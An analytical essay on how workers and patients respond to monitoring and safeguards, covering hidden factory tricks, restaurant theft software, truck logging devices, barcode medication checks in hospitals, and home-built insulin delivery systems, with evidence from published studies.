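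Many of the tricks that operators hid helped the line to meet its targets rather than covering for slack work. Operators earned a flat rate per shift, so they gained no money from working faster. When the students asked why they hid the tricks, operators first said that managers did not understand the work. They also said that explaining an improvement wasn't worth it, because they lacked the data that engineers would want and managers would blame the departure from procedure if something went wrong. One operator described the result as "Everyone is happy: management sees what they want to see". This resembles the shadow security that Kirlappos and colleagues found among office workers, who replaced unworkable rules with their own.

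Some of the hidden habits did involve protective equipment. Operators wore only one glove, or cut off the fingertips, because small parts were easier to handle with bare fingers. They put on full pairs when a customer visited. They said that many tasks did not need gloves, and they may have been right, but a visiting inspector would have seen full compliance either way. Bernstein recounts a similar case from Dalton's 1959 study, in which managers who were ordered to carry out surprise inspections telephoned ahead with the time and route.

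Bernstein returned ten months later to run an experiment. The plan was to make the lines more visible, but when engineers hung a curtain between two lines, an operator remarked that workers could be much more productive with curtains all the way round. Bernstein tested that idea instead. Two randomly chosen lines, each with a day shift and a night shift, worked inside curtains for five months, while another 28 line-shifts stayed in the open. The table gives the average number of defect-free units per hour.

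| Shifts | Open lines, before | Open lines, after | Curtained lines, before | Curtained lines, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 219.1 | 218.2 | 216.0 | 240.0 |
| Day | 219.2 | 215.4 | 220.1 | 233.1 |
| Night | 218.9 | 220.9 | 211.7 | 246.9 |

The curtained lines gained about 25 units an hour, or 12%, relative to the open lines. Bernstein's models that adjust for lasting differences between lines give smaller gains of 15 to 17 units. A more cautious analysis, which reduces each line to one average before the curtains and one after, gives a gain of 21 units, with a margin of error from roughly 2 to 40. The curtains probably helped, but the size of the benefit is uncertain because only two lines had them.

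People sometimes work harder just because they know they are in a study. Bernstein argues that this cannot explain the result, because the night shift believed the curtains were there for the day shift and still improved. In fact, it improved more than the day shift did. But crews swapped between days and nights roughly once a month, so every crew also spent time on the shift the curtains were supposedly for.

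The operators attributed the gain in roughly equal parts to fixing temporary problems without waiting for permission, trying out new ideas, and avoiding both interruptions and the effort of hiding what they were doing. The interruptions came from passing engineers and managers who stopped to chat or pick up parts, so a manager who watched quietly from a distance might have done less damage.

The curtains also left much of the monitoring in place. Computers still tracked each line's output, and managers could walk in at any time. The operators even asked for a large screen inside the curtain that showed their true progress towards the target, while the whiteboard outside still showed the smoothed figures. They seem to have objected much more to people policing their methods than to computers counting their results. That count would have exposed a shortcut that ruined a phone, but not one that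 injured a worker.

### Checks that reduced cheating and theft

In a dissertation on electronic monitoring, Siegel summarises psychological research as finding mostly negative effects on well-being and work attitudes but positive effects on performance. The factory Bernstein studied is an exception on performance. If the general pattern is right, many employees dislike monitoring but still comply with it, so people who object to a safeguard don't necessarily bypass it.

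MIT Sloan Management Review's *Rational Cheaters vs. Intrinsic Motivators* describes an experiment by Nagin, Rebitzer, Sanders and Taylor at a US telemarketing company. Employees phoned people to ask for donations and earned bonuses for exceeding their pledge targets, which gave them a reason to invent pledges. Managers phoned some donors back and deducted any unconfirmed pledges ("bad calls") from the caller's bonus total. For the experiment, the company changed the number of bad calls it reported to employees so that checking seemed weaker than it was.

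Cheating rose when checking seemed weaker, as the researchers' "rational cheater" model predicts. In this model, people cheat when they expect to get away with it. But a substantial number of callers did not cheat more. The researchers also surveyed callers about their attitudes to the company and received 156 responses. Callers with below-median scores made 79% more bad calls than the rest.

The researchers suggest that some people hold back because they feel indebted to an employer who treats them well, and that strict monitoring could erode this feeling. The experiment did not test this idea, since it only made monitoring look weaker. The link with attitudes could also run the other way, because a caller who keeps losing bonus money over bad calls may come to dislike the company.

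These callers responded to monitoring in the opposite way from the participants in Thiel's experiment. One likely reason is that they knew exactly what the company was checking and what the consequences of a bad call would be. The check was also relatively mild, since a manager could confirm a pledge without watching the caller.

*Cleaning House* (Pierce, Snow and McAfee, 2013) examined a similarly narrow check in a much larger setting, using about two years of data from 392 restaurants in five US chains that adopted software called Restaurant Guard. Servers can steal by pocketing a customer's cash and then cancelling the sale, or by moving items off a bill after the customer has paid. The software sent managers a weekly report of the most blatant cases. The vendor's installation team visited restaurants according to its own travel schedule, so the software did not go first to the restaurants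 with the worst theft. This largely avoids the cause-and-effect problem that undermines Thiel's survey.

Theft that the software could identify fell by 22%, or $24 a week per restaurant. The reduction grew from $7 a week in the first month to $48 in the third, so servers had not learned to evade the software by then. Total revenue rose by about 7%, or $2,975 a week, which is more than 100 times the fall in identified theft. Either servers had been stealing far more than the software could detect, or they started to sell more.

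Pierce and colleagues think servers made up for lost theft income by working harder for tips. Existing employees stole less and sold about $2 more an hour, so the change did not depend on replacing dishonest staff. Servers who had stolen before were more likely to leave, but seldom within two weeks of a theft report, which suggests that most of them resigned rather than being fired. Other servers gained an average of 2.25 hours of work a week. In the published version, Pierce, Snow and McAfee (2015) also examine whether a sense of fairness or a general feeling that managers were watching more closely contributed to the gains.

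The restaurant results are strong evidence that monitoring can deter misconduct without provoking enough resentment to cancel the benefit. Sales records can't show whether servers minded the software. Some servers may have switched to kinds of theft the software did not detect, although the rise in revenue makes it unlikely that they simply stole the same amount in other ways.

### Electronic logs for truck drivers

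US law limits truck drivers' working hours to reduce crashes caused by fatigue. Drivers used to record their hours in paper logbooks, which were easier to falsify than electronic records. On 18 December 2017, the Department of Transportation began requiring electronic logging devices in nearly all semi-trucks. The University of Arkansas' *New Research Questions Benefits of Federally Mandated Truck Monitoring Devices* reports the department's forecast that such a rule would prevent 1,844 crashes, 562 injuries and 26 deaths a year.

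In *Unintended responses to IT‐enabled monitoring*, Scott, Balthrop and Miller (2021) compared the carriers that the rule affected most with eight large carriers that had installed the devices years earlier and were less affected. The data covered four million roadside inspections and all federally recordable crashes between January 2017 and September 2018.

Supply Chain Dive reports that after the mandate, the share of inspections that found an hours violation fell from 6% to 3.8% under light enforcement, and then to 2.5% under strict enforcement. Carriers with a single truck had 43% fewer hours violations but 26% more violations for unsafe driving, such as speeding or following too closely. Crashes among small firms did not fall relative to those among large firms, and may have risen.

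Scott and colleagues call this "offense displacement", a term from criminology for a shift from one kind of offence to another. The drivers did not leave for a less supervised service or disable the device. They drove within their legal hours and, it seems, drove more dangerously during them. The simple model of net protection counts extra harm only among people who bypass a safeguard, but here it came from people who complied. If *e* is the extra harm among those who keep the safeguard, then:

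Net protection = (1 − *b*)(*c* − *e*) − *b*·*d*

This can be negative even if nobody bypasses the safeguard, as long as *e* is larger than *c*. The figures for single-truck carriers give a rough threshold. If crash harm is proportional to violations, the rule prevents 43% of the harm caused by driving over the hours limit and increases the harm caused by unsafe driving by 26%. It then does more harm than good if unsafe driving causes more than about 1.7 times as much harm as driving over the limit. The University of Arkansas summary describes the research link between fatigue and fatal truck crashes as fairly limited, and the link between unsafe driving and fatal crashes as much stronger. On those assumptions, a net loss is quite possible, although violations are only a crude guide to crashes.

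The speeding could have other causes. Inspectors who spent less time on logbooks may have written up more of the bad driving they saw. A change in freight demand may also have put more pressure on small firms than on large ones. The change in inspectors' focus can't explain why crashes did not fall, because crash counts do not depend on what inspectors look for. FreightWaves' *Federal law designed to make trucking safer may have aggravated worst issues* reported that the US government could not confirm whether the mandate had improved road safety.

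Resentment of the devices is probably not why drivers sped, although they did object to them. In Truckers News' *New book considers the impact of electronic logging devices on drivers*, the researcher Karen Levy says that drivers took the devices to mean "We don't trust you to tell the truth." Scott and colleagues attribute the speeding to drivers wanting to cover more miles, and so earn more, within hours that they could no longer stretch. A driver who lost two hours at a loading dock could once have hidden the delay in a paper log. With an electronic log, the easiest way to recover the time was to drive faster, even for a driver who thought the device entirely reasonable.

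### When monitoring deters and when it backfires

Monitoring had different results in the restaurants and the trucks, but in both it closed off one way of earning money and people turned to another. Servers could sell more drinks and give better service, which benefited their employers, while drivers could speed. To predict the effect of monitoring, an employer should therefore ask how workers will try to make up for what they lose. They may not try at all. Pierce and colleagues cite a study by Duflo and colleagues that found no such shift to other tasks among teachers whose attendance was monitored.

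Monitoring also works better when people can follow the rules and still do their jobs. The telemarketers could do theirs without inventing pledges. The phone assemblers could not always meet their targets by following the official procedure, so they hid more when they were watched more closely. In a workplace like that, managers need to fix the procedure before they can learn much from watching people work.

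Fair treatment also seems to matter, since both Thiel's studies and the call-centre survey found less misconduct among people who thought well of their employer. Thiel told Jean that employers should make clear what they will and won't monitor, and should not use the data to punish people. The advice against punishment partly conflicts with the call-centre evidence, because bonus deductions helped make the checks work there. *Monitoring your employees at work may actually make them slack off* (Mellor, 2022) mentions a study in which explaining the scope and purpose of monitoring raised employees' acceptance of it by about 70%. Acceptance is worth having, but it differs from compliance, and drivers who complied with the logging rule had not necessarily accepted it.

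Thiel also recommends measuring results instead of how people spend their time, which is close to what the curtains achieved. Safety results are harder to measure. A phone assembly line produces hundreds of units an hour, but an owner-driver may go years without a crash, so a clean record is weak evidence of safe driving. Regulators have to monitor something more frequent, such as driving hours, and drivers can then comply without becoming safer.

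Scott and colleagues suggest that carriers should also watch for drivers who accumulate unsafe-driving violations. That would cover behaviour the logging devices miss, but it would mean more oversight for people who already feel distrusted. Levy reports that many drivers see low pay and long waits at customers' sites as the industry's real problems. Paying drivers for waiting time would give them less reason to make up that time on the road, without requiring another device.

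## Barcode checks on hospital medicines

Logging devices in trucks only record what drivers do, but a hospital barcode check also intervenes just before a nurse gives a patient a drug. Unlike patients who alter their own insulin pumps, a nurse who skips the check puts someone else at risk.

*Impact of barcode medication administration on patient safety in UK hospital settings* (2025) estimates that staff in English hospitals make 37 million mistakes a year when giving medicines to patients, and that 2.8 million of these cause moderate or severe harm. Staff are also less likely to catch these mistakes than ones made earlier, when a doctor prescribes the drug or a pharmacist dispenses it.

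A nurse first scans their own badge, collects the drugs and compares the labels with the patient's electronic medication record. The nurse then scans the barcodes on each drug and on the patient's wristband. The software checks the scans against the doctor's order for the "five rights": right patient, drug, dose, route (by mouth or into a vein, for example) and time. If something doesn't match, the device beeps or displays a warning. The nurse can then correct the mistake, or override the warning and enter a reason. Nurses can also override the check when a barcode won't scan, so it rarely stops them from giving a drug.

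### Fifteen kinds of workaround

In *Workarounds to Barcode Medication Administration Systems*, Koppel, Wetterneck and colleagues (2008) studied how staff at five US hospitals used these systems between 2003 and 2006. They watched nurses at work, interviewed staff, attended hospital meetings, took part in a formal analysis of how the process could fail, and read a month of override logs. They expected any single method to miss a lot, because workarounds relate to medication errors and staff conduct, which staff are reluctant to discuss.

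The researchers found 15 kinds of workaround. In seven, staff left out a step, such as scanning the patient. In another, they recorded a drug as given before the patient had swallowed it. In the other seven, they did something the procedure did not allow. For example, nurses with several packets to give scanned one packet repeatedly, assuming the others held the same drug at the same strength. Some carried drugs for several patients at once. Others took tablets out of their packets and stuck the barcodes on their own sleeves to scan them all together. If a patient couldn't take everything, the leftover tablets stayed on the cart without labels.

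Staff also silenced the devices' audio alarms because they worried the noise would disturb patients, so warnings about the wrong drug or the wrong patient made no sound. When staff left the cart in the corridor, a nurse at the bedside couldn't see warnings on its screen.

### The copied wristband

The most troubling workaround left records that showed nothing wrong. Staff made extra copies of patients' wristband barcodes and attached them to carts, clipboards, doorjambs and even the scanner. Some nurses wore several patients' barcodes on a belt ring or on their sleeves. Staff could then scan a copy instead of reaching for the real wristband, which might be under a blanket or on a sleeping patient's arm.

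Suppose a nurse has two patients, in beds 4 and 5, and has taped a copy of each wristband to the cart. The nurse scans the copy for bed 4, then a heart tablet, and the software confirms that the patient in bed 4 is due this drug and dose now. Scanning a wristband is also supposed to confirm that the person about to take the tablet is the right one, but scanning a copy on the cart can't do that. If the nurse then gives the tablet to the patient in bed 5 by mistake, no warning appears. The record shows that the patient in bed 4 received the right drug on time, when in fact that patient has missed a dose and the patient in bed 5 has taken a drug that is not in their notes. Doctors may then base further decisions about both patients on a false record.

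If the nurse had overridden the patient scan and entered "wristband missing", the machine would not have checked the patient's identity either, but managers would have known the check was skipped. A run of such entries might have led them to a faulty wristband printer. Relias Media's *Staff Workarounds Pose Medication Error Risk* describes a health system that used its records this way. It found that some patient rooms had more scanning problems than others because of poor internet coverage, so it extended its network to them.

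Copied barcodes hide such problems, and pressure to comply can make this worse. Suppose, using invented numbers, that nurses on a ward give 1,000 doses. They scan the real wristband for 900 of them, scan a copy for 60, and override the check for 40. The ward's report shows 96% compliance because it counts the copies as valid scans. If managers then reprimand nurses for overriding, and 30 of the 40 overrides become scans of a copy, reported compliance rises to 99%. The true figure is still 90%, and managers have lost most of the override records they could have used to find out why nurses weren't scanning the wristbands.

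Nurses can use the same trick on the drug's barcode. Patient Safety Solutions' *Barcoding Better?* describes the first nurse its author saw using a new barcode system. The label on the drug was smudged, so the nurse copied and pasted a label from the hospital's ordering software. Safety organisations now call this "proxy scanning". *Implement strategies to prevent persistent medication errors and hazards* (2024), from the patient safety group ECRI, gives another example, scanning the barcode on an empty drip bag already hanging by the bed. One barrier hospitals reported in ECRI's *Survey shows room for improvement with three new best practices for hospitals* was that they had no way to prevent proxy scanning, which nurses sometimes did with barcode images they had found online.

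### Counting overrides and workarounds

In December 2005, staff at four of the hospitals that Koppel and colleagues studied overrode the barcode check for 10.3% of 307,698 medication administrations. They also overrode 4.2% of 142,203 patient checks. An override is not always a workaround, so these figures are not bypass rates. If a doctor orders 40 mg and the pharmacy sends two 20 mg tablets, the software may accept only a 40 mg barcode. A nurse who gives both tablets and overrides the warning has given the right dose. A nurse who can't scan a worn-out wristband may confirm the patient's identity in another way. The figures also leave out workarounds that produce no override, such as scanning a copy of a patient's wristband.

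Direct observation gives a better count. In *Association between workarounds and medication administration errors in bar-code-assisted medication administration*, van der Veen, van den Bemt and colleagues (2018) found at least one workaround in 66% of 5,793 administrations in Dutch hospitals. A later analysis of the same administrations, *Factors associated with workarounds in barcode-assisted medication administration in hospitals*, put the figure at 62.7% and found that the odds of a workaround were 3.6 times as high between 6 p.m. and 10 p.m. as in the morning. The most common workaround was not scanning anything.

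The odds of a medication error were about three times as high when there was a workaround. Workarounds probably caused some of the extra errors, but 78% of all the errors were omissions, where the patient didn't get a drug that was due. A drug missing from the cart, or a nurse with too many patients, could cause both a missed dose and a skipped scan.

### Why nurses worked around the check

Koppel and colleagues identified 31 probable causes of workarounds, and privacy is not among them, even though nurses log in with their own badges and the system records every alert, override and dose. The researchers asked about difficulties with the system, so nurses who resented being monitored had a chance to say so. The nurses mostly described equipment that failed and procedures that didn't suit the work, and the logs show a similar pattern.

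| Reason logged for the override | Drug checks | Patient checks |
|---|---|---|
| Would not scan, fault not specified | 24,620 | 318 |
| Barcode missing or unreadable | 5,062 | 3,631 |
| Flat battery, broken scanner or other equipment failure | 575 | 1,334 |
| Dose or formulation supplied did not match the order | 1,098 | none listed |
| Procedure did not fit the situation, such as a patient in isolation | 259 | 703 |
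| Scanning seen as unnecessary | 3 | 1 |

Patients had chewed, soaked or lost their wristbands. Some drug barcodes were unreadable because someone had covered them with a label reminding staff to scan them. Batteries failed so often that staff kept the devices charging constantly, which made the batteries fail sooner.

Technical faults are probably less common than the logs suggest, however, because a nurse who skips a scan to save time is unlikely to record that as the reason. *Barcode medication administration system use and safety implications* (2025), a study of a London hospital trust, found that nurses increasingly gave "barcode unreadable", the first option on the menu, as their reason for not scanning a drug. An observer also saw nurses dismiss the prompt without trying to scan, much as people with approval fatigue click through permission requests.

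Mulac, Mathiesen and colleagues (2021), in *Barcode medication administration technology use in hospital practice*, avoided this difficulty by recording which drugs had a barcode. They observed 44 nurses giving 884 drugs to 213 patients on two wards of a Norwegian hospital. Nurses did not scan 29% of the drugs, but about three-quarters of those (196 of 259) had no barcode. Nurses scanned 91% of the drugs that had one.

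Nurses also failed to scan 20% of the patients' wristbands, which Mulac and colleagues blame mainly on the equipment. The scanner was wired to a laptop on a bulky cart, which nurses often left in the corridor when they had only one or two drugs to give. These figures may be too favourable, because nurses knew about the observers and some said they were using the scanner only for that reason.

Intrusion explains part of the behaviour. Nurses muted the alarms and left sleeping patients unscanned because the check disturbed patients. Koppel and colleagues suggest that nurses may reasonably find it inappropriate to have to wake patients before giving a drug through a drip. Nurses in Norway also tended to give up scanning when the ward was busy because it slowed them down, as the compliance budget would predict.

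Even a nurse who thought the check reasonable could not scan a drug that had no barcode. Koppel and colleagues found no malice behind any workaround, and thought that repeating the rules or adding more might not reduce the workarounds.

### Errors fell despite the workarounds

The best-known evidence in favour of barcode checks comes from a US teaching hospital. *Effect of bar-code technology on the safety of medication administration* (Poon, Keohane and colleagues, 2010) compared hospital units before and after they adopted scanning together with an electronic medication record. Observers watched nurses give 14,041 doses. Excluding doses given early or late, the error rate fell from 11.5% to 6.8%, a relative reduction of 41%. The rate of errors that could have harmed the patient fell from 3.1% to 1.6%.

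The observers counted errors on working wards, so the 41% already reflects any scans that nurses skipped. If nurses skipped a fifth of scans, for instance, and errors were equally likely to arise whether or not they scanned, scanning would have caught about 52% of errors when nurses used it. Workarounds would then have reduced the hospital's overall protection by about ten percentage points, to 41%.

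Scanning may not account for all of the improvement. The electronic record was introduced at the same time, and it probably explains why errors in copying out orders disappeared on those units. The Australian Commission on Safety and Quality in Health Care's *Scanning medication administration systems* (2021) concludes that scanning is likely to reduce errors, but warns that much of the evidence comes from weak before-and-after comparisons, most of them in hospitals that were also introducing electronic records.

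Results also vary widely between hospitals. *Effect of automated unit dose dispensing with barcode scanning* describes six Dutch wards that introduced scanning along with individually packaged doses. Their error rate fell from 19.5% to 15.8%, a much smaller improvement than Poon and colleagues found.

More direct evidence indicates that the warnings stop some mistakes. In Norway, scanning stopped nurses from giving 11 of the 213 patients a wrongly dispensed drug. In a later one-year period, staff at the four hospitals that supplied the override logs apparently responded to 23,828 alerts by switching to a different drug or patient instead of overriding. That was nearly four alerts for every 1,000 checks. Some of these alerts will have been false, and nurses might have noticed some of the real mistakes without a warning.

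In the London study, nurses changed what they were doing after 82% of alerts about the wrong patient's wristband, but after only 27% of alerts about an expired or discontinued order. A copied wristband therefore disables the kind of warning that nurses are most likely to act on.

Staff can value a check and still work around it. In *Facilitators and barriers in using barcode technology to ensure safe medication dispensing* (2026), pharmacists at a children's hospital described obstacles that often led to workarounds. They still thought barcodes had made medicines safer and did not want to go back to working without them.

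### What reduced workarounds

The London study followed five wards for 16 months after the trust introduced scanning, covering 613,868 administrations. Scanning declined on four of them. On the busiest, an acute medical ward, the share of drugs nurses scanned fell from about a quarter to about 5%. The reason they gave most often for not scanning was that no scanner was available.

On the fifth ward, by contrast, scanning increased after a senior nurse started a campaign with the slogan "we scan because we can", which recognised the staff who scanned most. Senior nurses also asked the team what was going wrong with the system and tried to fix it. Scanning rose from under 20% of drugs to over 55%, and from 30% of patients to 75%. A similar ward without a campaign scanned 7% of its drugs over the whole period. The campaign may not explain the whole increase, because it ran on only one ward,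 with an unusually keen nurse, and part of the study took place during the COVID-19 pandemic.

Grailey, Brazier and Franklin (2024), in *Raising the barcode*, tested a similar idea with a comparison group. They worked with hospital staff to design feedback for nurses on their scanning, then introduced it on five wards. The share of drugs scanned rose by 23 percentage points relative to the comparison wards, from 15.0% to 38.1%. Most of the gain came in the first six weeks, and scanning levelled off over the remaining twelve. Nurses on the five wards still left more than 60% of drugs unscanned, and feedback can't solve the problem of drugs that have no barcode.

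Both projects measured success by the number of recorded scans, which includes scans of copied barcodes. This gives a nurse who wants to top the ward's ranking another reason to keep spare barcodes on the cart. There is no sign that this happened in London, but the scanning rate alone could not have revealed it.

US hospitals now have a strong incentive to report good figures. The Leapfrog Group, a non-profit that rates them on safety, has a standard for barcode checking. According to TechTarget, 47% of hospitals met it in 2018 and 93% in 2025. Besides scanning medicines, a hospital must have at least six of eight recommended practices for preventing workarounds to meet the standard in full, according to Leapfrog Group's *Factsheet* (2026).

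Other recent advice also focuses on removing the reasons for workarounds. The Institute for Safe Medication Practices, a US non-profit, wants hospitals to test barcodes before drugs reach the ward and to eliminate proxy scanning, as Becker's Hospital Review's *15 hospital best practices for medication safety* reports. InpharmD's *What are best practices for medication barcode scanning?* summarises the institute's 2026 guidance, which calls for a clear procedure for nurses to follow when a scan fails. These recommendations make sense given the known causes, but there is less evidence for them than for the feedback tested in the trial.

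Finding copied barcodes requires looking for them in person. ECRI's *Take action on the top five themes identified during ISMP consultations* recommends walking round the wards to learn why staff work around the check. Patient Safety Solutions adds that observers should make clear that nobody will be punished, and should sometimes ask nurses whether they would have done the task the same way unobserved. At least one nurse in the Norwegian study volunteered that they would have done it differently.

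## Insulin pumps that patients unlocked themselves

In type 1 diabetes, the immune system attacks the cells that make insulin, the hormone that lowers blood glucose. People with the condition must take insulin by injection or pump, and the dose they need keeps changing. Too little can lead to ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acids in the blood, while too much can cause severe hypoglycaemia, in which glucose falls so low that people cannot treat themselves and may have a seizure or die. O'Donnell and Quigley (2026) write in *Transformations in Diabetes Care* that living with the condition involves dozens of potentially life-and-death decisions every day.

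By the early 2010s, some patients had both a continuous glucose monitor, which tracks glucose through a sensor under the skin, and a pump, which delivers a steady background flow of insulin. But they still had to read the monitor and adjust the pump themselves, day and night. Manufacturers also made the readings available only on their own displays, so a parent at work could not check the glucose of a child at school.

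These closed designs were partly a safeguard, because a pump that accepts commands only from approved equipment is harder for a stranger or a faulty program to misuse. Regulators also reviewed which devices could safely work together. But the same restrictions kept patients from a treatment they needed.

### How patients connected the devices

People with diabetes and their relatives began to build the tools they wanted under the slogan #WeAreNotWaiting. An early result was Nightscout, free software that sent glucose readings to the internet, where a patient or parent could see them on any device. Unlike the older people in the QuietCare buildings, who hid from their sensors, these patients and parents decided who saw the data, and they went to great trouble to create more monitoring.

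In 2013, Dana Lewis, Scott Leibrand and others wrote a program that used glucose readings to adjust a pump automatically. They later published the code, which became the basis of OpenAPS and then AndroidAPS. Other volunteers developed Loop, an iPhone app, in 2015. The first approved commercial system of this kind followed in 2016, according to *Open-source technology in the treatment of people living with diabetes mellitus*, a position paper from the Austrian Diabetes Association.

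The systems all work in roughly the same way. Software on a phone or small computer receives each glucose reading, predicts where glucose is heading and raises or lowers the background flow of insulin. To make its prediction, Loop combines the expected rise from food with the expected fall from insulin, then corrects for recent trends. If it predicts low glucose, it cuts the flow in advance. In the basic version, users still enter their meals and set their own glucose target.

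Early versions of Loop relied on older Medtronic pumps that accepted unsecured remote commands. The weakness that let owners control their pumps could, in principle, have let an attacker control them too. Fixing it would protect everyone who used the pump as sold, but it would also stop owners from using the better systems they had built.

*Evidence on User-Led Innovation in Diabetes Technology (The OPEN Project)* explains that each user has to assemble their own system and use it at their own risk. O'Donnell and Quigley put the number of users at over 10,000 worldwide. That is a very small share of the people who could have built a system, since millions of Americans alone use glucose monitors and insulin delivery devices. Most of the others presumably lacked the time, skill or confidence, or had never heard of the idea.

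### What happened to users' glucose

The best evidence comes from the CREATE trial, reported in *Open-Source Automated Insulin Delivery in Type 1 Diabetes* (Burnside, Lewis and colleagues, 2022). The researchers randomly assigned 48 children and 49 adults to an open-source system or an ordinary pump and glucose monitor. The main measure was time in range, the share of the day that a patient's glucose is between 70 and 180 mg/dL (3.9 to 10.0 mmol/L).

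Over 24 weeks, average time in range rose from 61.2% to 71.2% among the 44 people with the open-source system and fell from 57.7% to 54.5% among the 53 in the comparison group. The adjusted difference was 14 percentage points (margin of error 9.2 to 18.8), or about three hours and 21 minutes a day. Children and adults benefited about equally. Nobody in either group had severe hypoglycaemia or ketoacidosis, though two people left the open-source group because of connection problems.

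The trial is strong evidence that the software controls glucose well, but weaker evidence that it is safe. The open-source group had no severe lows, but it contributed only about 20 person-years of use, so the true rate could still be as high as about 15 per 100 people a year. The researchers also paired a modified version of AndroidAPS with a preproduction pump, so participants did not have to take control of an old pump or assemble a system alone. Lewis, who helped to create OpenAPS, co-wrote the paper.

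Lum, Bailey and colleagues (2021), in *A Real-World Prospective Study of the Safety and Effectiveness of the Loop*, followed 558 new Loop users, aged 1 to 71, who built their own systems. Participants received no guidance from the study on how to use the app. Over six months, average time in range rose from 67% to 73%, and time at very low glucose fell slightly. Thirty-five people had a total of 51 severe lows, but the researchers attributed only one to Loop. There were no confirmed cases of ketoacidosis.

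That works out at 18.7 severe lows per 100 people a year, against a rate of 181 in the three months before the study. Loop probably didn't cause all of that drop. Participants reported the earlier episodes from memory, whereas the researchers checked the later ones against a strict definition. Some people may also have turned to Loop after an unusually bad few months and would have improved anyway. The rate during the study was higher than in trials of commercial systems. Lum and colleagues suggest this could be because they questioned participants every week, because participants lacked clinical supervision, or because the group was at higher risk.

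The study had no comparison group, and the researchers excluded 241 of the 799 people who enrolled, nearly all because they had supplied little or no data. If some of them gave up Loop after something went wrong, the results overstate its safety. Some of the researchers also worked for Tidepool, a non-profit that planned to use the findings to seek approval for its own version of the app.

By this time, patients could often choose an approved automated system instead, which was harder for home-built systems to outperform. Hejla, Hawke and colleagues (2026), in *Open-source automated insulin delivery shows comparable glycemic outcomes*, compared the two among young people in British Columbia and found similar glucose control. Families had chosen their own systems, so the groups may have differed in other ways. Still, the result suggests that bypassing had the most medical benefit when no approved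 equivalent was available.

### The overdose behind the 2019 warning

In May 2019, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) warned patients not to use diabetes devices it had not authorised, after receiving a report of a patient who needed medical treatment after an insulin overdose. The Los Angeles Times article *A diabetes patient hurt by a do-it-yourself pancreas prompts an FDA warning* (2019) reported that the patient survived.

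The patient's sensor was authorised, but an unauthorised device picked up its signal and converted it into glucose values using its own algorithm. ACP's *Do not use unauthorized devices for diabetes management, FDA warns* (2019) describes how those values then went to an unauthorised dosing system, which gave too much insulin. Health Data Management's *FDA issues warning about use of diabetes management devices* reports that the FDA could not tell whether the readings were wrong or the dosing software had misinterpreted them.

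One report is not enough to establish how often such overdoses happen, and patients using unauthorised systems may not report their mistakes. But it does show that the regulator's review was meant to catch components that can each work well alone and still be dangerous together. A patient may have no way to discover that danger in advance.

The FDA acknowledged that patients built these systems because of cost or personal preference. Alongside the warning, it committed to streamlining approval of devices that patients could combine safely.

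### From workaround to approved product

The FDA responded by setting separate requirements for each part of an automated system. Tidepool describes three categories: a pump that can work safely with more than one controller, a glucose monitor accurate enough to guide insulin doses, and an "interoperable automated glycemic controller", the software that calculates the dose. A company can then seek clearance for its software without a new review of the whole system, although each part still needs clearance to work with specific partners.

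Howard Look, whose daughter has type 1 diabetes, founded Tidepool in 2013. He told T1D Exchange that in 2018 Tidepool brought the volunteers' Loop code into its existing quality-management system. RegDataLab's *510(k) K203689* records that Tidepool applied for clearance of its version, Tidepool Loop, in December 2020 and that the FDA granted it in January 2023. The app was available only by prescription, for people aged six and over.

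*A European regulatory pathway for Tidepool loop* (Downey, O'Donnell et al., 2023) describes how the clearance worked. Tidepool had to show that its app was substantially equivalent to one already on the market, Tandem's Control-IQ, and provide clinical evidence of safety. For the evidence, it submitted an observational study of Loop users. People who had bypassed the approved system thus supplied the data that got a version of their workaround approved. The official version is harder to change than the original, because any significant change to its dosing algorithm needs new clearance.

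Approval did not immediately help patients. In late 2023, no pump on sale was cleared to work with the app, and established manufacturers had chosen to keep their systems closed. A new company, Sequel Med Tech, later released twiist, a pump whose algorithm is based on Tidepool Loop. The FDA cleared the pump in 2024, and HME News' *Sequel Med Tech’s twiist now available nationwide* reports that it later went on sale across the US.

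In October 2026, the FDA also cleared twiist for adults with type 2 diabetes who take insulin. Bellini (2026), in *Diabetes Dialogue*, reports that in a 13-week trial of 307 such adults, time in range rose from 57% to 73%, with no severe hypoglycaemia. The approved product still depends on capable users, and Sequel Med Tech's *Personalized Diabetes Control* says it is not for anyone who cannot maintain sufficient self-care skills or see their healthcare provider regularly.

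This route has helped patients outside the US less, because twiist is not yet available there. Downey and colleagues expected the European Union to put Tidepool Loop in its highest risk class. To claim in the EU that the app is equivalent to an existing high-risk device, Tidepool would need a contract giving it access to the other manufacturer's technical documents, and a competitor has little reason to sign one.

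Home-built systems therefore remain in use, sometimes with doctors' support. A Canadian clinic, BCDiabetes, sets them up for patients, and the Steno Diabetes Centre in Denmark has hosted sessions where experienced users show newcomers how to build one. But O'Donnell and Quigley warn that stronger device security may make it too much work for volunteers to keep connecting to new equipment. Manufacturers cite cybersecurity and the protection of users' data, which are legitimate concerns. An official connection with proper security would give owners access and keep strangers out, but manufacturers would have to agree to offer one.

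### Why this bypass helped

There is good evidence, besides the bypass itself, that the pioneers objected to being blocked. *Examining the Emotional and Physical Health Impact* traces the movement's beginnings to frustration over access to real-time glucose data. Later users had more varied motives. Those in the study by Lum and colleagues enrolled in 2019, about three years after the first commercial system was approved, and 37 of them had already used a commercial system, the Medtronic 670G. *Mapping the Landscape of Do-it-Yourself Medicine* names lower cost and poor local availability as reasons some people may still choose a home-built system. Someone who finds the approved system too expensive doesn't necessarily think its safeguards are excessive.

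In the simple model of net protection, bypassing a safeguard makes people safer overall only when their replacement prevents more harm than the safeguard did (*d* must be lower than −*c*). The CREATE trial comes close to testing this. Its comparison group used a pump and a monitor that did not work together, roughly what a patient who respected the block would have had before automated systems were on sale, and that group did worse. The most important condition was therefore that the block left people with poorly controlled glucose and that they had something better to replace it with.

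Expertise mattered too, but mostly that of the people who wrote and tested the software. Most CREATE participants had never used automated insulin delivery, The Hospitalist reports, and they still benefited. Building a system at home requires more expertise from the user. In the study by Lum and colleagues, about 85% of participants (or their parents, for children) had at least a bachelor's degree, and 70% of the households that reported their income earned $100,000 or more. The difficulty of building a system probably kept out many people who would have made dangerous mistakes, along with others who would have benefited.

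The volunteers also replaced official review with their own checks. Anyone could inspect the code, and experienced users helped newcomers. Developers tested Loop's connection to the Omnipod pump for months before releasing it in April 2019. When users of another system, iAPS, thought its lead developer was releasing updates without enough testing or peer review, about 50 volunteers started a separate project, Trio. O'Donnell and Quigley see this split as evidence that the community can regulate itself. But O'Donnell belongs to the movement, and the episode also shows that users of a popular system had reason to doubt its updates for a while.

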